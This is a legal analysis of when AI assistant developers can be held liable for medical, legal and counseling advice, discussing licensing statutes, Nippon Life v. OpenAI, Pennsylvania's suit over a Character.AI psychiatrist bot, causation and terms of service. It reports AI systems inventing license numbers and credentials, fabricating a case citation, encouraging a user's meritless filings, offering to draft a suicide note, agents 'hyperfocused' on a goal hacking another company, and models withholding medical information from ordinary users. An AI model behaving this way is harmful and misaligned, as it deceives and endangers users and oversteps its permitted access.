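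In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the leading case on licensing statutes, a patient became paralyzed after treatment by a New York chiropractor who had no medical license. The trial judge let the jury treat the missing license as evidence of negligence, and New York's highest court reversed. It reasoned that the lack of a license could not itself injure the patient, as careless treatment could, because an unlicensed person may treat someone skillfully. The court agreed, however, that the chiropractor had to meet the standard of the doctors whose work he claimed to do.

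New York's legislature later changed that result. In a personal injury case, the state's rules of evidence now treat unlicensed medical practice as initial proof of negligence, which the defendant can rebut. In states that still follow *Brown*, Mara would have to show that the answer itself was careless, so the licensing statute would add little to her claim.

Defendants can also argue that licensing statutes are a poor fit for chatbots because no state offers them a license, whereas a chiropractor can go to medical school and apply for one. Plaintiffs would reply that this makes the violation clearer, because a company that cannot get a license should not offer work that only licensed people may do.

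### The assistant as doctor

Most suits over medical advice, including Winters's, now allege that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license. In the epilepsy case, which Law360 reported, that argument doesn't depend on what the assistant called itself, because designing a schedule for reducing medication is close to the core of a doctor's work.

*Turner-Scott v. OpenAI* is a harder test. The family of Sam Nelson, the student who died of an overdose, filed the suit in May 2026, and no jury has heard the allegations. A doctor would have a duty to warn a patient about a dangerous mix of drugs even if the patient was using them recreationally, but OpenAI can answer that Nelson was never its patient. Section 323 may therefore suit the family better than malpractice, because it depends on the help ChatGPT gave rather than on a professional relationship.

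A newer California statute, Assembly Bill 489, took effect on January 1, 2026. It prohibits companies that develop or deploy AI systems from using terms, letters or phrases that imply the system has a healthcare license or that a licensed person is giving the advice. The ban applies to what the system displays as well as to advertising. The state's licensing boards enforce the statute, and each prohibited use counts as a separate violation.

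AB 489 would be a better basis for negligence per se than an ordinary licensing statute. The reasoning in *Brown* is weaker when the violation is a false impression, because a patient who believes a doctor is advising her may follow advice she would otherwise have checked. But the statute came too late for Nelson and Winters, who were both injured in 2025. It probably would not help Mara either, since an advertisement that compares an assistant's accuracy with a physician's does not clearly imply that the assistant has a license. A character named "Dr. Mara" or the letters "MD" beside an answer would be much easier to challenge.

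### The assistant as lawyer: *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The leading case on legal advice is unusual because the plaintiff is not the ChatGPT user. The American insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago on March 4. The user, Graciela Dela Torre, was the insurer's opponent in earlier litigation.

Dela Torre worked for Nippon Express USA, which had a group disability policy with Nippon Life. The insurer approved her claim for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow in 2019 and stopped her benefits in November 2021. She sued, and the parties settled in January 2024. She released all her claims under the policy, and the court dismissed the case with prejudice, which meant she could not bring it again.

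A year later, she told her lawyer that she believed the settlement rested on errors. He replied that she had signed a release and could not reopen the case. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT concluded that he was. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the lawsuit. In it she argued, among other things, that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February 2025 and found that she was simply having "second thoughts".

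She had already started a second suit against two other companies, and in March 2025 she added Nippon Life to it. Accounts differ on how much she filed. Counting only the first case, ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports more than 60 filings and a subpoena across both cases. The lists in the complaint total 87 separate papers, not counting the original motion to reopen.

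One of those papers cited a court decision that Nippon Life could not find. When the insurer asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT produced a summary with the same citation. In another filing, Dela Torre demanded medical proof from Nippon Life's lawyer, who had been in an accident, after the judge had given him more time. Nippon Life argues that she could not have filed so much without ChatGPT, partly because of her hand and elbow injuries.

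### The three claims against OpenAI

Nippon Life claims that OpenAI committed the tort of **interference with contract** by wrongly inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement. It also alleges that OpenAI helped her commit **abuse of process**, the use of court procedures for an improper purpose, in this case harassment. Its third claim is that OpenAI practiced law without a license. The insurer wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order that OpenAI stop practicing law in Illinois.

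In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and so has no legal knowledge or skill to apply, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. It called ChatGPT a research aid that improves access to justice. OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments. It also said that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice.

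In response, Nippon Life shifted its focus from ChatGPT to OpenAI. According to Kalish, the insurer argued that OpenAI is responsible for its tool, showed intent in how it trained the model, and knew about Dela Torre's chats because it monitors conversations. Nippon Life also cited OpenAI's account of a separate incident in which AI agents hacked into another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which Nippon Life says contradicts OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a system that merely predicts words. OpenAI answers that a system can be persistent without desiring a result.

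The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, when Kalish published his article, with no ruling on OpenAI's motion.

The interference claim looks weak. According to the complaint itself, Illinois law requires knowledge of the contract and intentional inducement. Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, but having that message on its servers does not obviously mean OpenAI knew about it. The Hugging Face incident shows that some OpenAI models pursue goals stubbornly, but not that anyone at OpenAI, or ChatGPT itself, wanted to undo a disability settlement. The abuse of process claim has the same problem, because helping someone commit that tort generally requires knowing about it.

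The licensing claim raises the question of who counts as a "person" under the Illinois statutes on legal practice. Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* points out that ChatGPT cannot join a bar, sign court papers or face professional discipline, but the defendant is OpenAI, and Illinois law normally lets "person" include corporations. In a 1933 case that Nippon Life cites, the Illinois Supreme Court held an association of taxpayers in contempt for practicing law through attorneys it had hired.

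Kalish explains that Nippon Life relies on the Attorney Act, which dates from the 1800s and was aimed at unlicensed individuals, rather than on a 1917 act that expressly bars corporations from providing legal services. The Attorney Act treats a violation as contempt of court, so even a ruling that OpenAI practiced law would not settle whether it owes Nippon Life any money.

A 2007 case about bankruptcy software, *In re Reynoso*, gives the insurer some support. A website asked customers for their financial details, chose which legal exemptions to claim, and produced completed court forms. It advertised that its system "knows the law". The Ninth Circuit held that the company behind the website had practiced law without a license, even though the advice was automated. OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT uses no legal knowledge is also hard to reconcile with its 2023 announcement that GPT-4 had passed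 a simulated bar exam.

Kalish accuses OpenAI of wanting to "have its cake and eat it too" by promoting ChatGPT's help to litigants while denying that it gives legal advice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a book of legal forms also helps litigants without advising them. But the comparison is limited because ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a lawyer's letter and tell his client that he is manipulating her.

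### An opponent's claim and a user's claim

Nippon Life would probably lose a malpractice claim even if ChatGPT were a licensed lawyer. A lawyer owes duties to the client, and in *Pelham v. Griesheimer* (1982) the Illinois Supreme Court allowed others to sue for malpractice only when the lawyer's work was mainly meant to benefit them. Nippon Life was an opponent in litigation, which is almost the opposite of an intended beneficiary, so it makes sense that the insurer pleaded intentional torts rather than negligence.

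Lawyers also have protections that OpenAI may have given up. In *Schott v. Glover* (1982), an Illinois appeals court held that a lawyer who advises a client to break a contract is not liable for interference unless he acts with actual malice. OpenAI cannot easily claim this protection for honest advice while insisting that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and gives no advice.

Dela Torre herself might have a better argument that OpenAI owed her a duty. Pierga concludes that ChatGPT's help would probably have counted as unauthorized practice under the *Togstad* test if a person had given it, because it assessed her own circumstances and helped draft her filings. But it's unclear what she lost. Her case had ended a year before she asked ChatGPT about it, so the advice did not make her lose a claim she still had. She may have lost money and her lawyers' services, but most courts restrict negligence claims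 for purely financial loss.

A client may also lose confidentiality when she moves from a lawyer to an assistant. Eran Kahana's *Designed to Cross*, published by Stanford Law School, describes two federal rulings from February 10, 2026. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents a criminal defendant had made with Anthropic's Claude, because Claude is not a licensed professional with duties to a client. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan treated ChatGPT as a tool and protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT materials as her own preparation for trial. Neither ruling concerns liability, but a plaintiff who wants to hold OpenAI to a lawyer's duties would be asking a court to treat an assistant more like a lawyer than either judge did.

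Kahana would treat the case as one of defective design rather than ask whether ChatGPT practiced law. He argues that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to firmly refuse to give conclusions about a particular user's legal position, and that a court could apply that standard to any legal assistant. He also thinks the interference and abuse of process claims may survive because they require only that meritless filings were foreseeable, but this seems wrong because those torts require intent. The design theory is more promising for an injured user, though strict product liability normally excludes losses like Nippon Life's legal fees.

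### The assistant as counselor: "Emilie"

Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies concerns a chatbot that explicitly claimed to hold a license. The facts come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on May 1. A state investigator opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

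The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. It said it could assess whether medication might help, because this was "within my remit as a Doctor". It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London and practiced for seven years. When he asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave an invalid license number.

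The state alleges that the company broke the Medical Practice Act. The Shapiro Administration said it wanted a preliminary injunction to stop the company's characters from posing as licensed medical professionals. The act lets the state obtain an injunction without showing that anyone was hurt, which makes its case much easier than an injured user's. But an injunction would not compensate anybody, and a user who wanted damages would still have to prove that Emilie's claims led her to do something that harmed her.

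Character Technologies can argue that its characters are fiction and that users know it. That argument is reasonable for a wizard or a detective, but less convincing for a character that gives a license number when asked directly about its license, since a user who asks may be trying to find out whether the character is real. The company might also invoke Section 230 if a user wrote Emilie's description, but the company's own model produced the license number.

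Other companies' chatbots have also claimed false medical credentials. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes a test in which a reporter for Spotlight PA, a news organization, talked to doctor characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. All five gave a false Pennsylvania license number when asked. Some of the characters were ready-made, but the reporter had to write the descriptions of others. This weakens the comparison with Emilie, because a user who has just told a chatbot to play a doctor has less reason to believe its credentials.

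### When conversation becomes therapy

People tell general-purpose assistants about their troubles, even though the assistants are rarely presented as psychiatrists. A licensing rule therefore has to distinguish treatment from conversation.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, enacted in August 2025, bars companies from offering or advertising therapy in the state, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts peer support, religious counseling and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

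An app called "AI Therapist" would clearly violate the Illinois act. ChatGPT probably would not violate it just because a lonely user confides in it, although the state could argue otherwise if ChatGPT diagnosed him and planned his treatment over several weeks. By November 2026, seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots: Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Ruder 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*). CBS News reports that a suit in California, which is not on that list, alleges that ChatGPT violated state law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

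California's case law is less favorable to plaintiffs who compare an assistant to a counselor. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a man who killed himself sued the pastors who had counseled him. The state's supreme court held that counselors who are not therapists have no duty to prevent a suicide or refer a suicidal person to a professional. It worried that liability would discourage people from offering counseling.

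OpenAI has good reason to cite *Nally* in the San Francisco cases. The plaintiffs can answer that the pastors in *Nally* were not offering a product and that the complaints against OpenAI allege more than a failure to help. In *Raine*, for example, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT offered to draft a suicide note.

A therapist's duties would also extend to people other than the user. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his psychologist that he planned to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognizes such a danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. If OpenAI had a therapist's duties, the Tumbler Ridge families would have a much clearer argument that it should have reported the shooter. A judge may hesitate to impose that duty on a service with more than a billion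 users.

| | Doctor | Lawyer | Counselor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is likely to sue | The patient or her family | The user, or her opponent as in *Nippon Life* | The family after a suicide, or the state |
| Typical loss | Injury or death | A lost claim, property or legal fees | Suicide or psychological harm |
| Licensing rule | Only licensed people may practice; California also bans implying that an AI has a license | Only licensed people may practice, but anyone may represent herself | Some states ban AI therapy, usually with room for self-help |
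| Main obstacle | Showing that a company that never claimed to be a doctor owed a doctor's duty | Recovering a purely financial loss, or proving intent if the plaintiff is an opponent | Separating therapy from ordinary conversation |

### False authority and access to help

The argument for licensing is that users can't judge a practitioner's competence themselves. In an 1841 case that Kalish describes, the Illinois Supreme Court refused a legal brief signed by an unlicensed agent, explaining that the rule protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". The Pennsylvania Medical Society's *PAMED Supports Commonwealth Lawsuit to Protect Patients from Misleading AI Medical Bots* (2026) makes a similar argument in support of the suit over Emilie. A patient can't inspect a chatbot's training, so she takes a license number to mean that someone else has.

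The professions also have an interest in keeping competitors out. Kalish notes that for much of the nineteenth century many states let almost anyone represent a party in court, and that lawyers later faced competition from corporations that did legal work without them. Many people still can't afford a lawyer. People without a lawyer brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got too little or no help with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. For people who can't afford a lawyer, the realistic alternative to an AI assistant is often a search engine or no help at all.

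Better access to legal help costs opponents money, because they have to pay someone to answer the filings. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Judges can fine the litigant. Pierga reports that a Missouri appeals court imposed a $10,000 penalty over invented cases. In January 2026, however, the federal appeals court in Chicago declined to punish a self-represented man. Some courts are trying to make AI help more reliable. Alaska's court system, for example, worked with a legal technology company on a chatbot for people without lawyers.

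Banning false credentials restricts access to help much less than banning advice does. Nobody loses useful help if Emilie stops inventing license numbers, so AB 489 and the Pennsylvania suit are fairly easy to defend. A rule against tailored answers, however, would stop an assistant from telling a tenant how many days she has to respond to an eviction notice. She could keep or lose her home depending on whether that answer is right.

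New York's Senate Bill 7263 is closer to a ban on advice. As introduced in 2025, it would make a company that offers a chatbot liable for substantive answers that would amount to unlicensed practice if a person gave them. It covers law and many health professions. Injured users could sue for their actual damages, and a company could not escape liability just by telling them they were talking to a machine. Ruder's November 2026 list of therapy bans does not include New York, but it might omit a broader law like this one.

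Under such a statute, Mara would not need *Togstad*, section 299A or negligence per se to establish a duty. Developers would have a strong reason to refuse questions like hers, and some people with no pharmacist to call would then guess. The First Amendment may not prevent a state from enacting such a statute. In *Upsolve v. James*, a nonprofit wanted to train volunteers to help people answer debt-collection suits. It won a preliminary ruling against New York's ban on unlicensed legal advice in 2022, but a federal appeals court set that ruling aside in 2025.

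Texas favored public access in a similar dispute over older software. In 1999 a federal judge banned the sale of *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that filled in legal forms, as unauthorized practice of law. Within months the legislature exempted such software from the definition of legal practice, provided that it clearly and conspicuously states that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. The exemption only permits the sale of the software. It does not guarantee that the forms are correct or give customers a new right to compensation if they rely on a wrong one.

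## Proving cause, measuring loss and testing the terms of service

Even if a court finds that the developer sold Mara a defective product or broke its promise about accuracy, she recovers nothing unless that failure caused her loss and the law compensates that kind of loss. The developer will also argue that she gave up most of her rights when she accepted its terms of service.

### What would have happened otherwise

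Mara has to prove two things about cause. The first is that the two medicines together, rather than the illness she was taking them for, injured her. A toxicologist can testify about that. The second is that she would not have taken both if the assistant had answered correctly or given a proper warning.

The second point is harder to prove because it concerns something that never happened. Nichols (2019), in *The Heeding Presumption In South Carolina*, calls it a matter of psychology, whereas the cause of a car's rollover is a matter of physics. The best evidence is often the injured person's testimony that she would have acted differently, and a jury knows she has a reason to say so.

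Mara could prove causation more easily for her design claim than for her warning claim. With a database check, the assistant would have told her that the combination was dangerous. She asked because she wanted to know, so a jury would readily believe that she'd have followed the answer. With only a better warning, the assistant would still have called the combination safe, but added that she should ask a pharmacist. Mara would have to prove that she would have done so, and the company would point to the pharmacist's leaflet she left unread in her drawer.

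The Supreme Court of California set the state's rule on hindsight in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024). Michelle Himes had 26 sessions of electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression after at least nine drugs had failed. She said the device's maker had never warned her doctor of permanent brain damage and memory loss. Her doctor would have recommended the treatment even with a stronger warning. The court held that she could still prove causation if the doctor would have passed that warning on and an "objectively prudent person" in her position would then have refused. Her own belief, in hindsight, that she would have refused is not decisive.

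*Himes* concerned a prescription device, and the court did not extend its test to ordinary products. If a judge applied that test in an assistant case, it would help a plaintiff whose own testimony is weak. In *Defensive AI*, Gringras finds it hard to see how anyone could deny that a reasonable person would have seen a doctor after learning that her symptoms might be fatal. That seems right for someone whose only advice came from the assistant. It is less certain for Winters, the Florida pastor, because people at his church had already told him to go to the hospital.

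### The presumption that users follow warnings

Some states spare the plaintiff this problem with the **heeding presumption**. The court assumes that she would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the company produces evidence that she would not have.

The presumption grew out of an official comment to section 402A of the Restatement (Second), written to protect sellers, which says that a seller who gives a warning "may reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded". In *Technical Chemical Co. v. Jacobs* (1972), a can of refrigerant exploded in the hand of a man who had connected it to the wrong side of his car's air conditioner. The Texas Supreme Court reasoned that since the assumption helps a seller who gave a warning, it should also help a user who received none. The seller could rebut the presumption with evidence that the user was, for example, illiterate, drunk or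 habitually careless.

New Jersey's supreme court adopted the same rule for policy reasons in *Coffman v. Keene* (1993), an asbestos case. It kept the presumption because it gives companies a reason to warn and spares courts a dispute over self-serving testimony, though the court agreed with the manufacturer that the comment was not evidence of how people behave.

States remain divided over the presumption, and the Restatement (Third) omits it, according to Hoffman (2017). Nevada and Montana have rejected the presumption. Nichols suggests a compromise in which courts would apply it when the injured person has died or can't testify, and otherwise require her to testify. That would help the families in the ChatGPT death cases but not Mara.

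The San Francisco plaintiffs probably cannot rely on it. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2004), the Ninth Circuit applied California law to the suicide of a man who had just started taking the antidepressant Zoloft. His widow lost because his doctor had not read Pfizer's existing warnings, so she could not show that a stronger warning would have changed anything.

Even where the presumption applies, a company can defeat it by showing that the user did not read warnings or ignored them, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *The Role of the Heeding Presumption in Failure to Warn Litigation*. An AI developer may have unusually good evidence of this in its records, which could show that Mara dismissed a health notice in half a second, or that she had ignored the assistant's advice to see a doctor five times before. In *Raine*, OpenAI could similarly use its count of more than 100 referrals to crisis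 resources to argue that one more would have made no difference. The family can answer that giving a referral and then continuing the conversation is very different from refusing to continue.

### Losing a chance of recovery

Some patients would probably have done badly even with good advice. Under the ordinary rule, a patient who loses a 40% chance of recovery through someone's carelessness gets no damages, because she cannot show that she would more likely than not have recovered.

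The best-known exception is the Supreme Court of Washington's *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative of Puget Sound* (1983). Leslie Herskovits went to his health provider with chest pain and a persistent cough, and the staff gave him cough medicine. About six months later, after another doctor became suspicious, he was diagnosed with lung cancer. His widow's expert put his chance of surviving five years at 39% if the staff had found the cancer at the start and 25% at diagnosis. The court let her claim go to a jury. Under the lead opinion's reasoning, barring such claims would let doctors neglect any patient whose chance of survival was below half without being liable.

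The lead opinion treated the reduced chance as evidence that the delay caused the death, though it limited the widow's damages. The concurrence instead treated the lost chance itself as the injury, an approach that *Loss-of-chance Doctrine in Washington* calls proportional. Under that approach, if a death would justify $1 million in damages, a loss of 14 percentage points would justify $140,000.

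Washington later adopted the concurrence. In *Dunnington v. Virginia Mason Medical Center* (2017), a podiatrist had mistaken a melanoma for a harmless growth, which allegedly deprived the patient of a 40% chance that the cancer would not return. The Supreme Court of Washington held that the patient must prove the mistake more likely than not deprived him of that chance. It also let the hospital argue that he was partly to blame because he had skipped a follow-up appointment and stayed away for more than three months.

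That history weakens part of Gringras's argument. He says a user who sues under section 323, the rule on people who start to help someone, needs to prove only that the assistant's false reassurance increased her risk. The lead opinion in *Herskovits* read the section that way, but Washington has since abandoned that reading, and courts elsewhere disagree.

A user also has to persuade a court to apply the doctrine outside medicine. Most states that accept it apply it in malpractice suits against doctors and hospitals. Texas rejects it, as did a California appeals court in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). Its critics complain that a client whose lawyer ruins a weak case can't use it, and a user who relied on an assistant for legal advice would be in the same position. A patient with good odds doesn't need the doctrine. If Winters can show that a hospital would probably have found his blood clots in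 June, he can claim all his damages under the ordinary rule.

### Suicide

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a deliberate act that broke the causal chain between a defendant's carelessness and the death. They made exceptions when the defendant had custody of the person, as a jail or psychiatric hospital does, or had caused the mental illness that led to the act. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable if he caused a mental condition that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, his conduct only had to be a substantial factor in the death.

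The long ChatGPT conversations don't fit this rule well, because weeks of discussion about whether and how to die look more like planning than an uncontrollable impulse. But those conversations are the families' best evidence that the assistant took part. The families will argue that the old rule was meant for defendants who injured someone and then had no further contact with him, whereas ChatGPT allegedly kept talking to Adam Raine about suicide until he died. A court that accepts this argument would probably ask whether suicide was the danger that made OpenAI's design careless.

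The families must also deal with other causes of death. Developers are likely to point to earlier mental illness and to stress outside the conversations, as Mondaq predicts, and many of these users had both. Those causes don't defeat a claim in California, where a substantial factor only has to contribute more than a "negligible or theoretical" amount. But the plaintiff normally still has to show that the person would have lived if the product hadn't been defective. Psychiatrists will testify for both sides, and a judge may exclude an expert who can show that chatbots endanger some users but not that a chatbot endangered this user.

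### What transcripts and re-runs can prove

Patients and doctors often disagree about what the doctor said. A chat usually leaves a timestamped written record, which Gringras considers a great advantage for plaintiffs. Mara's transcript would prove what she asked and what the assistant answered. If her next message was "great, I'll take both tonight", it would also be strong evidence that she relied on the answer.

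Gringras calls such a record "necessarily perfect", which goes too far. The record does not include what Mara read elsewhere, what her sister told her on the phone, or whether she did more than glance at the screen. Users delete chats and switch between accounts. The company may also have added hidden instructions, or details remembered from earlier conversations, that the user's copy does not show. The record can also hurt the plaintiff. Once she relies on it, the company will ask for the rest of her history, including any message saying she never listens to doctors.

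A plaintiff's expert could also put Mara's question to the model again, worded as a pharmacist would ask it. IatroBench, Gringras's study of six models, found that the models withheld important medical information from ordinary users but gave it to people who sounded like physicians. If the model answered the pharmacist's version correctly, the company could hardly claim that its model lacked the knowledge.

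Re-running the question once proves little, because a model's answers vary. An expert would need to run it many times, with and without the proposed safeguard. Suppose the original assistant gives the false answer in 30 of 1,000 runs, and a version with a database check gives it in 3. The check prevents 90% of the false answers, so it would probably have prevented Mara's. If the check only reduced the count to 20, it would prevent a third of them, and those numbers alone would not show that it would more likely than not have prevented hers.

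A developer can also mislead a jury with re-runs. If it asks the question 1,000 times and gets no false answers, the true error rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million similar questions. A low rate is relevant to whether the developer was careless or the design unreasonable, but it does not contradict the transcript, which already proves that the error happened once.

Changes to the model are a more serious obstacle. A developer may update an assistant every few weeks and eventually retire the model behind it. An expert who tests the current version would have to explain why the old one behaved similarly. Mara's lawyer should therefore immediately ask the company in writing to preserve the model, its hidden instructions, its settings and the database it consulted. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has a duty to keep relevant evidence, and a judge can penalize it for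 destroying any.

If the newer version answers correctly, Mara will want the jury to know. Federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because allowing that would discourage companies from fixing their products. They do allow this evidence to show that a fix was feasible, if the company denies that it was. California's courts, however, admit evidence of later improvements in strict liability cases.

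### Purely financial loss

The **economic loss rule** bars most product liability claims for purely financial harm. A person whose defective toaster burns down her kitchen can sue in tort, but one whose toaster stops working has to rely on her warranty. Courts reason that buyers and sellers can decide by contract who bears the risk that a product will disappoint. They also fear unlimited claims. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of a neighborhood, because almost anyone nearby could have claimed a similar loss.

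This rule weakens claims over legal advice the most, because bad legal advice usually makes a person lose money, a legal claim or a home rather than her health. A client can sue her human lawyer for such losses because the lawyer has a professional duty to protect her finances. An AI user has no equivalent claim unless a court imposes a similar duty on the developer.

The usual reasons for the rule apply only partly to an assistant. If an assistant tells one subscriber the wrong deadline, the developer does not face claims from a whole neighborhood, because it knows exactly who received the answer. But the developer has a very large number of subscribers, and it set a price of $20 a month without knowing whether they would ask about a $50 deposit or a $5 million inheritance.

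In tort, the best way around the economic loss rule is a claim for negligent misrepresentation under section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which allows recovery of financial loss from people who carelessly supply false information in the course of their business. A developer seems to fit that description. However, the section refers to guidance for "business transactions", so a shopkeeper who asked about a commercial lease has a better claim than a tenant who asked about her apartment. The user must also have been justified in relying on the answer, and the developer would cite its warning that the assistant makes mistakes.

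The economic loss rule can also reverse which side wants the assistant classified as a product. In 2013 Florida's supreme court limited the rule to product liability. So although an injured Florida user wants the assistant to be a product, one who lost only money might prefer to call it a service.

### Emotional harm without physical injury

A person who suffers a bodily injury can also recover for the distress that goes with it. If distress is the only harm, most states impose extra conditions on a negligence claim. Some require a physical impact or physical symptoms, and others require that the plaintiff was in immediate physical danger. The aim is to exclude trivial or invented claims, but these conditions also exclude some serious ones.

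In *De Leon v. DraftKings* (2025), a federal judge in New York dismissed claims that an online gambling service had addicted its users. The judge held that New York law requires physical injury for a product liability claim, Mondaq reports. A user who became dependent on an assistant, or who spent a month terrified by its false diagnosis, would face the same objection in New York.

California is more receptive to claims for emotional distress without physical injury. In *Molien v. Kaiser Foundation Hospitals* (1980), a doctor wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and should tell her husband, and their marriage broke up. The state's supreme court let the husband sue for serious emotional distress. Later decisions limited the case to people to whom the defendant directly owed a duty. A user who received a false diagnosis from an assistant could argue that she qualifies because the answer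 was about her.

Relatives have a harder time recovering damages. A parent in California can usually recover for the shock of a child's injury only if she was present and aware of it as it happened, so reading the transcript afterward is not enough. After a death, the family has a separate wrongful death claim, which covers lost financial support and the loss of the person's love and company, but not grief.

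### Disclaimers of warranty

Developers try to limit all these claims through their terms of service. Those terms bind a user only if the company gave her reasonable notice of them and she clearly agreed, for example by clicking a button beside a visible link. Companies also change their terms. Under OpenAI's terms of August 2023, which Fortnow and Kim examined, the company could post a revised version and treat continued use as acceptance. The parties may therefore have to establish first which version applied on the day of the harmful answer.

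If Article 2 of the UCC covers the subscription, the company can disclaim the implied warranties fairly easily. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 2-316*, a phrase such as "as is" is usually enough. A more specific disclaimer of the warranty of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and, if written, must be conspicuous. A few state statutes, including California's Song-Beverly Act, impose stricter requirements on the seller.

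An express promise is much harder to disclaim. The same section requires courts to read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent if they reasonably can, and to ignore the disclaimer if they cannot. "Answers health questions as accurately as a physician" cannot reasonably be reconciled with "we make no warranties", so the promise prevails.

The greater threat to Mara is a clause, like the one in OpenAI's 2023 terms, that calls the written terms the "entire agreement". Under the **parol evidence rule**, a party usually can't use earlier statements to contradict a contract that both sides meant to be complete. Fortnow and Kim warn that such a clause and a disclaimer may together defeat an express warranty, citing two federal decisions over vehicles. The rule mainly protects companies from invented claims about what a salesperson said, which is a small risk when the promise is in the company's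 own published advertisement. Still, Mara's lawyer should also plead misrepresentation and deceptive advertising, because the rule doesn't normally block evidence of deception.

### Caps on damages

OpenAI's 2023 terms limited its total liability to the greater of "the amount you paid" for the service over the previous 12 months and $100. Amazon's 2023 terms for its services, including the voice assistant Alexa, disclaimed liability for "any damages of any kind", to the extent the law allows. For its devices, Amazon capped its liability at the greater of $50 and the price of the device.

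The UCC allows caps on damages but treats bodily injury differently from other losses. Under section 2-719, in the New York State Senate's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, a limit on damages for personal injury from consumer goods is "prima facie unconscionable", meaning a court presumes it is too unfair to enforce unless the company shows otherwise. No such presumption applies when "the loss is commercial". The section does not define that phrase, and a consumer who loses a legal claim does not clearly fit either category.

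The case closest to Mara's is the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Collins v. Uniroyal* (1974). Uniroyal guaranteed its tires against blowouts and advertised, "If it only saves your life once, it's a bargain." The guarantee limited buyers to repair or replacement. One buyer died after a blowout. None of the three experts could identify a defect. The jury rejected the strict liability claim but awarded $125,000 for breach of the express warranty. The court upheld the award, reasoning that people buy such a tire to protect their lives, so it was "patently unconscionable" to offer only the price of a tire when one failed and killed someone.

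Justice Robert Clifford dissented. He argued that Uniroyal had promised more than the law required and should have been free to decide what it would owe for breaking that extra promise. He expected companies to respond by promising less. AI developers may well do so, but the majority's answer is more persuasive here, because nobody who reads that an assistant is as accurate as a physician expects only $240 if its answer puts her in the hospital.

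In his dissent, Clifford also accepted a point that matters more to most injured users, that a disclaimer or cap has no effect on a strict product liability claim. The Restatement (Third) takes the same position on bodily injury from new products. If Mara wins on the missing database check, the cap does not apply.

### Releases of negligence

A negligence claim depends on a different body of law, under which people can sometimes agree in advance not to sue over carelessness. The leading case limiting such agreements is the Supreme Court of California's *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963). Hugo Tunkl entered a charitable research hospital in great pain. The admission form released the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, provided it had chosen them carefully. The court held the release void because it affected the public interest.

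It listed six signs of such a contract, and a contract needs to have only some of them. The table applies these signs to a general-purpose assistant.

| Sign of a public-interest contract | Tunkl's hospital | An assistant answering health questions |
|---|---|---|
| A business suitable for regulation | Yes | Probably |
| An important service, often a necessity | Yes | Disputed, since other sources of help exist |
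| Open to any member of the public who qualifies | Yes | Yes |
| Much stronger bargaining position | Yes | Yes |
| Standard terms, with no option to pay more for protection | Yes | Usually |
| Control over the customer's person or property | Yes | Weak, since the user decides what to do |

The company would compare itself to a gym, since California courts often enforce releases for exercise and sports. *Assumption of Risk in Consumer Contracts and the Distraction of Unconscionability* argues that courts have drifted away from *Tunkl* and now tend to ask whether a release is unconscionable, set a very high bar for finding that it is, and enforce it. The comparison is fair when someone uses the assistant to write poems, but much weaker when the company advertises answers to health questions. A judge might reasonably enforce the release for the first use and not the second.

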